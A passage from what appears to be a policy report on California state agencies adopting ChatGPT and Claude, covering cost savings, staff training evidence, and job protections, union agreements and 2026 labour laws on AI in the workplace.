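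Even savings of $1,700 would far exceed the annual cost of ChatGPT under California's agreement, which at the rates used earlier would be $24 for a medium user and $240 for a heavy user. Eight hours of training would add $400 in staff time. ChatGPT therefore looks like a good purchase for employees who read and write a lot, even after large corrections to the reported savings.

If 1,000 employees each gain 9.5 useful minutes a day, the total is 158 hours a day, or about 20 full-time jobs. The department still pays all 1,000 people, so the gain depends on employees spending those hours on something residents need, such as answering letters within a week instead of two. A manager could measure this by giving ChatGPT to one of two similar teams first, then comparing how many letters each team finishes and how many corrections those letters need.

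### Training state staff

*Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026) reports that California has developed more than 20 AI training courses for state workers since 2023. The number of courses is a poor measure of how well staff learn to use the tools. In the UK work department, 89% of users taught themselves by experimenting, and most of those interviewed did not remember attending a formal session. They wanted short lessons for their type of job and a page of useful prompts.

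In the business department, people who spent at least two hours teaching themselves were more satisfied with Copilot. Official training made little difference unless people had at least five hours of it. People who already liked Copilot may have chosen to spend more time learning it, so the extra practice may not have caused the higher satisfaction.

Experience alone does not seem to remove the need for help with AI tools. GSA's *Learning about employees' experience and support needs while using AI* reports that frequent users in a federal trial also wanted more training and support, even though they knew the output could be inaccurate.

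Pennsylvania requires employees to complete training before they get access, and 6,000 were enrolled by August 2026. California's departments could do the same, even though OpenAI charges nothing for an account. They would also need to give staff time to learn, since some participants in Pennsylvania thought ChatGPT could help with their workload but were too busy to find out how.

### Jobs, unions and the 2026 labour measures

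When Newsom announced the Claude agreement in June, he said that AI "should not replace the human work of government" but should help workers move faster, solve problems and deliver better results. This statement of policy leaves departments some room to employ fewer people. A department that saved 158 hours of work a day could avoid layoffs and still leave 20 posts empty as people retired.

The month before, Newsom had signed an executive order on AI's effects on work. It directs state agencies to build a framework for responding to "potential workforce disruption" and to ensure that workers are not left behind. Such a framework could help people who lose their jobs to AI, including public employees, but planning for job losses does not commit the state to avoid causing them.

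Pennsylvania's state employees have firmer protection. When the state announced its ChatGPT pilot, Steve Catanese, president of SEIU Local 668, asked for an agreement to protect the jobs of the 10,000 state workers his union represents. The state agreed that human workers would oversee and review what AI tools produce. It also affirmed that a public employee is a person, which Catanese considered especially important. In a separate public letter, Governor Josh Shapiro wrote that the state did not intend to replace its employees with AI.

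Catanese said many members were still seriously worried about their long-term future, while others hoped AI would reduce their workload. He acknowledged that the protections might not last forever. As far as he knew, no other state had given a union collectively bargained protections on AI. Newsom did not announce a similar agreement with California's unions alongside the Claude deal.

A rule that a person must review AI output protects the quality of decisions, but it does not set the number of reviewers. A department could comply by having one employee check work that five people used to do. A union concerned about jobs could also ask for a commitment to fill vacancies, or for notice before a department reduces staff because of AI. California departments may already have to notify or bargain with a union before they introduce a tool, which would give unions a chance to make these requests.

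In the state legislature, labour leaders pushed for several bills on AI at work. On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed some of them, including limits on the use of AI in patient care and in firing people, according to CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026). When CalMatters published its report, he had until the end of that day to decide on several others, including two to protect health care workers.

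Each law's definition of an employer or health care provider determines whether the new limits apply to a state department or county. A county hospital should check whether they apply before it uses ChatGPT in decisions about patients, as should any public employer before using it to help decide whether to fire someone. Most of the gains in these trials came from drafting, summarising and translating, so a department can start with those tasks and keep AI out of decisions about its own staff.
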